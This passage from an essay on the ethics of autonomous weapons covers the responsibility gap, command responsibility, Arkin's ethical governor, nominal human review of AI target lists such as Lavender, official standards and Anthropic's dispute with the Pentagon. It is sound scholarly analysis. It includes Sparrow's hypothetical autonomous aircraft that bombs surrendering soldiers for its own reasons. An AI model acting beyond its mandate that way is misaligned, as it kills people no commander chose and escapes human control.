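The two sides of that comparison have no common unit. At the river crossing, the commander weighed deaths against deaths. Suppose that a strike on a headquarters in the basement of a block of flats would probably kill four residents and delay a counter-attack by six hours. An analyst could try to convert the hours into soldiers' lives, but the delay might save a whole brigade or, if the counter-attack is a feint, nobody. Even with a perfect forecast, someone would still have to decide what counts as excessive. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two sides the same relative weight.

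According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), critics of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) doubt that machines can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the judgement depends on context and is hard to quantify. People find it hard to quantify too. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have expected excessive harm, so the number of people a strike actually kills, whether none or many, does not determine whether it was lawful. A court can examine a commander's reasons. A ministry could instead give its software a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target, but that limit would not account for changes in a particular target's military value. For example, a headquarters may lose most of its value within days if its general asks for surrender terms.

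### A child picks up a rifle

The soldier in the Ministry of Defence's example, who must tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun, has to apply all of these rules within a few seconds. Suppose a boy of about ten picks up the rifle of a fighter who has just died in the street, while a patrol watches from sixty metres away.

A classifier that labels a boy carrying a rifle "person with rifle" is correct, but the label does not settle his legal status. He may want to sell the rifle or play with it, and he is a civilian until he takes a direct part in the fighting. *Robots at war*, an old newsletter article from Scientists for Global Responsibility, describes a hypothetical robot that kills a girl who points her ice cream at it because she wants to share. Image recognition has improved so much since then that telling a rifle from an ice cream is now relatively easy, but judging the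 boy's intentions is still difficult for both soldiers and software.

If the boy aims at the patrol, he becomes a lawful target. The ban on using children under fifteen as fighters binds the people who recruit them and gives him no immunity from return fire. The patrol should still take any feasible precaution, such as shouting or getting behind a wall. Proportionality concerns the two smaller children standing behind him, because the rule covers harm to civilians, not to the target.

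A robot would have an advantage here because waiting to be sure would put equipment at risk rather than a soldier's life. Suppose the software estimates a 30 per cent chance that the boy will fire in the next few seconds. Somebody has to choose the probability at which the robot shoots, and if no person is in the line of fire, they could set it to wait until he pulls the trigger. The boy might then be safer than he would be facing a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, and the person who chose the setting would be responsible for that restraint.

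An enemy can exploit mercy that is programmed into a machine as a fixed rule. If an army's robots never fire first at anyone shorter than 1.4 metres, its enemy will notice and start sending children. Soldiers' restraint varies from person to person, which makes it harder to exploit but also harder to rely on.

### The responsibility gap

If the robot shoots the boy while he is still a civilian, someone should be held responsible. According to a well-known argument, nobody fairly could be if the weapon were sufficiently autonomous.

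The argument began with civilian machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everybody knows how a candle normally behaves and that knowledge gives him control. If the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. People lack this knowledge of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The failure was also not a defect in the ordinary sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make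 errors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, carries the idea into war. In his scenario an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
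2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control or predict.
3. The programmers could do neither, because the aircraft learned from experience. They may also have warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets.
4. The commander sent the aircraft, but her orders did not determine what it attacked.
5. The aircraft cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
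6. So nobody is responsible, and using such a weapon is unjust.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a kind of weapon that *typically* leaves nobody to blame, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

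On Sparrow's premise about punishment, breaking the aircraft up for parts would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that would oblige people to compensate it if it turned out to be innocent. An army would gain nothing by building such a machine, because losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier. Sparrow compares machines that cannot suffer in this way to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear the blame themselves.

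Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes Sparrow's argument from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments. Better policy might remove those worries, but no policy would help if Sparrow is right.

### Commanders and forces they do not fully control

Most replies dispute the premise about the commander. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) points out that she chose whether to activate the weapon, so she had control when it mattered. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he compares to long-range artillery. A gunner cannot predict exactly where a shell will land, but whoever orders the strike accepts that risk. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets.

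However, commanders already answer for soldiers, who make their own choices. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) examines the doctrine of command responsibility as a way to close the gap. Under this doctrine, a superior is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she had actual control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A colonel who hears that one of her platoons is beating prisoners and does nothing can go to prison for beatings she neither ordered nor saw. By analogy, if she knows from two earlier incidents that a drone's software mistakes stretcher parties for mortar teams, and she sends it over a battlefield full of wounded men, she is at fault for the resulting deaths.

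Command responsibility does not transfer to machines unchanged. The doctrine holds a commander liable for a crime that somebody else committed, but a drone has no guilty mind and so commits no crime. The commander also cannot punish a drone, only ground it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, therefore propose adapting command responsibility and the law on accessories to a crime to cover such cases.

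Even if adapted, the doctrine would still leave what Oimann calls hard cases, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Suppose the drone passed every sensible test and then attacked a stretcher party for the first time, which nobody had reason to expect. Soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, which are usually not war crimes, and few people think this makes it wrong for armies to use soldiers. If the drone keeps making the mistake, its commanders can no longer say that they did not know about it. A software update complicates this, because it may remove the known fault and introduce one that nobody has seen.

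The argument therefore does not show that nobody is responsible for the weapons armies use now. But it gives commanders a strong reason not to deploy a weapon whose behaviour they cannot keep within known limits, and a commander who deploys one anyway is to blame for that choice.

Oimann and Salatino also compare the doctrine with how people assign blame. In an experiment they describe, Kneer and Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States versions of Sparrow's scenario. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether the pilot was human or a machine, while Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible when it was a machine. But the commander of the machine still received less blame than a human pilot did, so part of the pilot's share of the blame seemed to disappear.

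Commanders may also feel less responsible than others think they are. People tend to underestimate the time between their own deliberate act and its result, and psychologists use this effect to measure how strongly someone feels like the author of an event. Caspar and colleagues found in 2018 that in a chain of command this feeling weakens both in the person who gives an order and in the person who obeys it. Oimann and Salatino do not think this excuses commanders, since people generally hold them responsible anyway. But the finding suggests that an army should not rely on a feeling of authorship to make commanders careful.

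Blame is also only part of what a bereaved family may want. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those it affected, nobody who can account for it to the public, and nobody who takes on the duty of preventing the next one. A general can accept blame for a strike by signing a letter but may be unable to tell a father why the software selected his car as a target. The commander's sign-off on the strike could even make matters worse. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and approval procedures can work as a "moral car wash", after which leaders regard a killing as technically authorised and no longer as their own.

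### Whether it matters who decides

Suppose that these problems had solutions, so that the weapon attacked only lawful targets and a named general answered for every death. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, would still have objected. Asaro set out his case in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), and Heyns made a similar one in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Put together, their argument from human dignity goes like this:

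1. Killing someone is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether that person's death is necessary.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can consider this.
3. Machines do not understand it.
4. So a machine that selects and kills people does so arbitrarily, even if the law would have allowed a person to kill them.

The main difficulty with this argument is that much of ordinary war would fail the test. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider the men in it individually, and a bomb that destroys a barracks kills cooks as well as officers. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody decided to attack that trench on that night, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack people whom nobody had in mind. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it supports a duty to decide which people or places a weapon may attack, and for how long, more clearly than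 a duty to approve every shot.

It is also unclear whether human attention dignifies a death, since a soldier who kills out of hatred has considered his victim closely. If machines killed 60 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed 100, the people living there might reasonably prefer the machines. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, then tries to explain why such targeting may still fail to show the enemy proper respect.

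Scharre moves the argument from the person who dies to the people who kill. He regards human beings as moral agents who weaken themselves if they use algorithms as a crutch. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes him as saying that someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asking of a society that handed it to machines, "what sort of people would we be?" This avoids the problem about shelled trenches, because a gunner can bear the moral burden of killing men he never saw. But it leaves open how many extra deaths a society should accept to keep its moral character, and the people who would die as a result might belong to another country.

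### Arkin's case for machines

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It does not panic, seek revenge or get tired. It can combine information from many sensors before it acts, and it will not discard evidence that contradicts an earlier conclusion. It could also record what the soldiers beside it do, which might discourage them from committing crimes.

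Arkin supports this with a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or destroying property unnecessarily. Soldiers and Marines who reported high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

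He also proposed a design, the *ethical governor*, which sits between a weapon's decision to fire and its trigger. The weapon may fire only if its orders require the attack and no prohibition in its memory applies. The governor then searches for the weapon and aim-point that would cause the least harm nearby, and blocks the shot if every option would cause too much harm. One of his simulations recreated a 2006 decision by US forces not to attack a large group of Taliban fighters they had found in a cemetery.

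Arkin claims only that such a machine might do better than soldiers in particular situations, not that it would be perfect. If it did, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths, which is why the Ministry of Defence accepts that a state might struggle to justify not using such weapons. Anyone who rejects them on principle would have to explain why those deaths are acceptable.

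The practical difficulties are large. The governor can protect a cemetery only if the site has been identified as one. It can enforce a limit on civilian harm, but a person has to decide how much an attack is worth. A robot doesn't need to shoot early to protect itself, but an army that is losing many expensive robots may set the rest to shoot sooner. Nobody has yet published a field comparison of how soldiers and autonomous weapons treat civilians in similar circumstances, so the claim that machines would do better is still a prediction.

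Whether machines would reduce war crimes also depends on why soldiers commit them. Machines would help where the crimes come from fear, anger and exhaustion, but could make things worse where governments order them. A massacre normally needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may warn the victims, miss on purpose or, like Thompson, intervene. A government that wanted to destroy a village with robots might need only a few loyal technicians. Heyns made the related point that machines lack compassion as well as hatred.

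If Arkin were right, people would have less to do at the moment of firing and more to do beforehand. Someone would still have to decide whether to fight, which rules and limits to load, and whether to send the machines into a particular street. In the case of the boy with the rifle, an officer could refuse to send robots where children live, but once they were there nobody could look at this boy and decide to spare him. People would still be responsible, but for choices they had made days or months earlier. Most of the ethical contribution would come from ministers, lawyers, engineers and senior commanders, and almost none from the soldier in the street.

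### Taking the blame for the machine

Keeping an ethical role may harm people in several ways, one of which is that they take the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. In both, she argues, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the control systems that had confused them.

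The fatal Uber crash of 2018 fits the pattern well, because engineers had disconnected the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but the case shows how differently the law can treat a company and the operator of its car.

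Devitt extends the idea to soldiers. Besides the "bad apples" who choose to do wrong and the "mad apples" who do not know what they are doing, there may be "cooked apples", sane people whom a complex information system has put in an impossible position.

Elish relies on case studies, which show that operators sometimes take the blame for a system's failures but not how often. In one military case, however, neither the American nor the British inquiry blamed the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. Crumple zones are therefore avoidable, at least where investigators look beyond the operator.

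Anyone who wants to close the responsibility gap by blaming commanders still faces a serious problem. Sparrow saw that this would be unfair to officers who could not control the machine. Oimann and Salatino mention a proposal for a "blank check", under which people agree in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. That may be reasonable for a general who is free to reject the system, but it is much less so for a lieutenant ordered to operate it. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the Army's commanders must already exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI that they did not build. The fairness of this depends largely on whether they can test the software, ignore it or send it back.

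### Losing moral skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that automation could also leave soldiers less able to make moral decisions. She saw moral judgement as a skill that people acquire by repeatedly facing hard choices and living with the results. A lieutenant who has to decide at a checkpoint whether a speeding car is an attack or a family in a hurry learns something a lecture cannot teach. If software makes that decision for twenty years, the colonels who would set the limits for Arkin's robots will never have learned to make it themselves.

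Vallor's argument resembles the one that Ringquist and Thompson base on Aristotle, and the evidence for both is indirect. Airline pilots' thinking skills faded when they relied on automation, and moral skill may fade in the same way. But no long-term study has followed soldiers' moral judgement as their work became more automated, partly because moral judgement is hard to score. Researchers could avoid arguing about right answers by testing what officers notice, for example whether they ask who lives in a farmhouse before they approve a strike on guns beside it.

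Vallor herself has written that technology can raise moral skill as well as lower it. Alexander quotes Christian Brose, a former staff director of the US Senate's armed services committee, who expects machines to free soldiers from technical chores so that more of them can concentrate on the ethics of war. But free time alone would not give soldiers practice in making moral choices. Alexander recommends adding moral dilemmas that involve AI advice to ordinary military exercises, so that people face such choices before they matter.

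### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting damage to the conscience of someone who has done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Alexander, a US Navy officer, distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which comes mainly from fear and causes flashbacks and constant alertness. People with moral injuries suffer more from guilt, shame and loss of trust. Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who named the condition after treating Vietnam veterans, emphasised betrayal by someone in authority.

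Scharre suggests that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing. Alexander doubts this. He notes that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots, mourned the ones they lost and asked for damaged robots to be repaired rather than replaced. People this close to a machine may feel implicated in what it does. He also uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and most people would think less of him if he did not. An officer whose drone kills a family may feel the same, even if an inquiry finds that she was not at fault.

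The nearest data come from crews of remotely piloted aircraft. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety. Another review that Alexander cites found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. Distance evidently protects people less than one might expect. But these studies mostly measured other conditions, and drone crews choose to fire, which the operator of an autonomous weapon would not. Alexander acknowledges that nobody has data on such operators.

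He also reports a suggestion by Jai Galliott, who studies military ethics, that taking the decision away from operators could itself cause injury if the system stops them from acting on their own values. This would come close to Shay's idea of betrayal, because an officer whom the army holds responsible for a weapon she has no power to stop would have reason to feel both guilty and betrayed. Researchers could start by interviewing officers who already approve targets that software nominates. They would need to interview them again years later, because people who kill at a distance may not think hard about it until long after they leave the service.

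## When a human decision is real and when it is only formal

When software nominates targets, the officers who approve them may be deciding very little. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence warned that AI could filter information until an operator had only one rational choice, creating "the illusion of a human made decision".

The suspected missile launcher at the edge of the village shows how this could happen. The officer's screen might show a box labelled "launcher, 94 per cent", a battery within range, an estimate of no civilian deaths, and buttons to approve or reject. Almost anyone would approve. But the software may have left out last week's photograph of a timber lorry in the same spot because the match scored just below the threshold for display. Nobody has lied to the officer or pressured her, but whoever set that threshold has largely made her decision, probably without knowing the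 village exists.

### Five tests of a real decision

If she would still have approved the strike had the vehicle been a lorry, her approval protected nobody. Her decision is real to the extent that she could have noticed the mistake and stopped the strike. To notice it, she needs evidence that could contradict the software, time to examine that evidence, and enough understanding of the software to know where it goes wrong. To stop the strike, she needs an alternative and the power to choose it.

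| Test | Question to ask | Sign that the decision is only formal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could she examine the evidence before she had to answer? | She has seconds for a file that takes minutes to read |
| Independent information | Could anything she saw have contradicted the software? | Every picture and number comes from the same program |
| Understanding | Does she know what the score measures and when it is usually wrong? | She reads "94 per cent" as a fact about this vehicle |
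| Alternatives | Could she wait, look again or choose another weapon? | The screen offers one plan |
| Power to refuse | Can she say no as easily as yes? | Approval takes one click and refusal takes a letter to a colonel |

A decision has to pass all five tests to count as real. An officer who studies the software's picture for an hour, for example, still has no other source of information. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that she is right, because even a careful officer can misjudge a decoy. A careless officer may also happen to approve a genuine launcher as a target.

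An army can't apply the tests by counting how often officers agree with the software. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree 98 times, and someone who approves everything will agree 100 times. Airports face the same problem with baggage screeners, who see very few real weapons, so their scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image. A headquarters could similarly insert 20 targets it knows are wrong. If an officer rejects three, her review stops about 15 per cent of errors of that kind. The system would have to block the other 17 before they reached any gun.

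The Ministry also observes that people stay more alert when searching for something than when monitoring a system. A headquarters could therefore ask the reviewer to look for reasons against the strike, such as washing on a line or fresh tyre tracks from a lorry, instead of asking whether she agrees with the label.

### How many reviewers a headquarters needs

In 2021 an Israeli officer published a book called *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, identifies him as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The book describes people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets, and proposes a machine that could produce tens of thousands of targets. It also says that people will still make the decision to attack. Removing the bottleneck while keeping that decision human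 would require many more reviewers or much shorter reviews.

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets in a day, and each officer can spend eight hours a day reviewing them:

| Time per target | Total for 100 targets | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
| 2 hours | 200 hours | 25 |

A half-hour review takes 90 times as long as a 20-second one. If a second officer has to check each target independently, the half-hour reviews need 13 officers instead of seven. The American corps using Maven aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, half-hour reviews would occupy 500 people at once, and the corps's targeting cell had about 20.

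Officers can cut corners because they have too many targets to review, even if nobody orders them to. Three reviewers working eight hours a day have about 14 minutes for each of 100 targets. If a software update doubles the number of nominated targets, they have about seven minutes for each. The commander can avoid this by adding reviewers or by capping nominations at the number the existing reviewers can handle.

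She can also sort the targets. Suppose 80 of the 100 are guns in open fields that need five minutes each, and 20 are close to houses and need an hour each. The total is under 27 hours, so four officers can do it, and the difficult targets get twice as long as they would if every target got half an hour. But if the software does the sorting and misses a farmhouse, it will put that target in the easy pile, where it gets only five minutes. To catch such errors, officers would need to spend the full hour on each target in a random sample of the easy pile.

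### Lavender in Gaza

Abraham's investigation relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender, a program that drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on features they shared with known members, such as patterns of communication. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

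According to this account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. In a Guardian report kept by the AI Incident Database, a user of the system recalled handling dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

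The Israeli military denies most of this. Its statement, published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. On the five tests, the two accounts compare as follows:

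| Test | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds for a junior target | No figure |
| Independent information | No duty to look at the raw intelligence | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Understanding | No duty to check why the software chose someone | The tool only helps analysts to organise intelligence |
| Alternatives | Bombing the family home was the first option | The military reviews each target and picks a suitable munition |
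| Power to refuse | Officers were in effect to treat the list as an order | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds them partly consistent. Directives can require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip, and "database" is a fair name for a table of people with scores. The accounts are harder to reconcile on prediction, because a rating of how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction. A 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained on video is further evidence against the military's denial. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, though he also said that people of flesh and blood made the decisions.

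The claim about 20 seconds depends on the accounts of anonymous officers. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the accounts with that newspaper (Fortune, 2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, although the evidence suggests that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which concerns the quality of the officers' information more than the time they spent reviewing it. Computer logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long each file stayed open, whether officers opened the raw intelligence and how many targets they rejected.

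If the officers are right, their one check, that the target was male, had little value. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so it treated a female target as a mistake. The check could therefore catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. If ten of 100 people were wrongly marked and three of those ten were women, the check would leave seven errors among 97 targets.

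The 90 per cent figure also implies 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, and the true number was probably higher if the threshold was lowered. One officer said that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, who were presumably less likely to be militants than those in the original sample. People can also be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers, so the software could have matched its training data perfectly and still selected civilians.

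Reviewers had little time partly because the army chose to target so many people. Reviewing 37,000 people for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which is about 77 officers working eight hours a day for a month. That is a lot of trained analysts, but possible for an army that had called up some 300,000 reservists. Spending a whole working day on each person would have required more than 1,200 officers. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks because he thought junior militants did not justify the manpower. He accepted that some civilians would die by mistake as a result.

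People did make real decisions in this account, but they made them earlier and at a higher level. Commanders chose to adopt the lists, and somebody set the threshold. Two sources said the army also allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the military says it assesses each strike individually. If the sources are right, then by the time an officer opened a file, these choices had largely determined who would die.

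A senior officer told Abraham that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a better argument for the software than cost. It is a good reason to have software check the decisions of angry people, but a weaker reason for them to stop checking the software, because the person who chooses its threshold may be just as angry.

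### American targeting in 2026

Less is public about how American officers reviewed targets in the 2026 bombing campaign against Iran. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a March Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude, Anthropic's language model, "in support of its bombing campaign in Iran".

"Support" covers tasks with very different risks. If a model summarises an intercepted call, an analyst can compare the summary with the recording. If it ranks 500 possible targets, officers may never open the file on number 400, even if the model ranked it there by mistake. The quoted words do not specify which of these tasks Claude did, or what anyone did with its output. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) makes the general point that public information does not always establish how far people were involved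 in a particular attack. The reported use is good evidence that a language model had a part in a real campaign, but it does not show that software chose the targets or that officers reviewed them properly.

An inquiry into a mistaken strike would need the name of the officer who approved it, the version of the software, a copy of what was on her screen, and the evidence that the software had left out. It would also help to know how many targets she had already reviewed that day and whether she had ever refused one. Unless the headquarters keeps these records automatically, her signature on the approval may be the only evidence that survives.

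### What the official standards require

Governments and campaigners have proposed several phrases to describe the human role. The words are similar, but their demands differ.

| Standard | Key words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How much judgement, and whether it covers each target |
| UK policy, which JSP 936 puts into practice | "context-appropriate human involvement" | What an involved person can change |
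| Campaigners' proposal | "meaningful human control" | What makes control meaningful |
| UN expert group | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Who decides what suits the context |

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues still cited the 2023 version in their 2026 paper. It requires designers to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a weapon can comply even if its operators are too busy to exercise any. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. "Judgment" is also looser than "control", because a commander can use her judgement when she launches a weapon and have no control afterwards. And judgement "over the use of force" need not mean judgement about each target.

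The UK Ministry of Defence called for "meaningful human accountability" in 2018, in the same paragraph as its warning about illusory decisions. Accountability would not solve that problem, since an army can hold an officer accountable for a choice that software had already made for her. The Ministry adopted a fuller policy in 2022, and in 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on how to make military AI dependable. "Involvement" is the weakest term in the table, because anyone who presses a button is involved. But the policy also requires clearly defined means of human control and an understanding of a system's outputs among the people concerned. It applies to all military AI, including decision support. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons, but the Pentagon also has separate AI principles with a similarly wide scope.

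The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Two years later, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that it might involve informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a trained operator. Their list covers information and understanding well but leaves out the power to refuse. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' "control" and drops "meaningful".

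There is a gap in how governments define autonomous weapons. In the American definition, which Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This depends only on whether a person intervenes, not on how well. A manufacturer could take a weapon outside the definition by adding an approval button, even if the officer who presses it has three seconds and no information. Lavender is also outside the definition, because it was software and aircrews dropped the bombs. An international ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have affected it.

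Better definitions are hard to write. The UK Ministry of Defence describes how Nevada legislators who wanted to allow driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decisions. The definition accidentally included ordinary cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and they soon repealed the law. Definitions can also be too narrow. Hepworth and colleagues note that China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but its criteria for such weapons were so implausible that hardly any weapon could have met them.

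A minimum review time would not work as a definition either, because ten minutes is far too long when a missile is incoming and may be too short when the target is a house full of people. Governments could instead require armies to measure and record whether reviewers can catch errors, and to show the results to an inspector with security clearance.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the review conference that November, the treaty's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether the instrument would be binding.

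The conference did not settle that question. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

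A month before the conference, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure.

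Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That would give them stronger wording but would not bind the states most likely to use the weapons. The law of war, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, still applies to every autonomous weapon. If the person approving a target could not have caught a mistake, their approval is weak evidence that anyone carried out that duty.

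### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, Anthropic tried to set limits on the military use of its AI model, Claude, that the government had not set. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

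Talks broke down in public in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers, as Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, explains. The results conflicted:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily in March and permanently in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
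- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in September. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company, which builds restrictions into Claude, might alter the model to stop it doing national security work. In October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision* reports the company's claim that the judges had ignored evidence of retaliation.

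Both sides have a reasonable point about who should decide. A commander who learns mid-battle that her software won't perform a lawful task has lost some of her control to an unelected company. But a restriction that both parties know about before they sign is like any other limit on equipment, and a buyer who dislikes it can buy from someone else. The courts ruled on procurement and retaliation, so neither decision establishes how much human control a weapon needs.

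Anthropic's limit on weapons covered only *fully* autonomous ones, so most of the problem in this section would have remained even if the company had won its dispute completely. As the dispute has been reported, a system would have stayed within that limit if an officer approved a target from Claude's list after 20 seconds. The company's terms, like the official standards, require a person in the process but do not guarantee that the person can do anything useful there.

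### When speed decides

Strict approval rules can also get people killed. Suppose a warship's radar picks up eight missiles 20 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will hit in about 67 seconds. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, the crew have about 47 seconds to launch. An officer who spends ten seconds approving each shot can approve only four in that time, so the other four missiles will get through.

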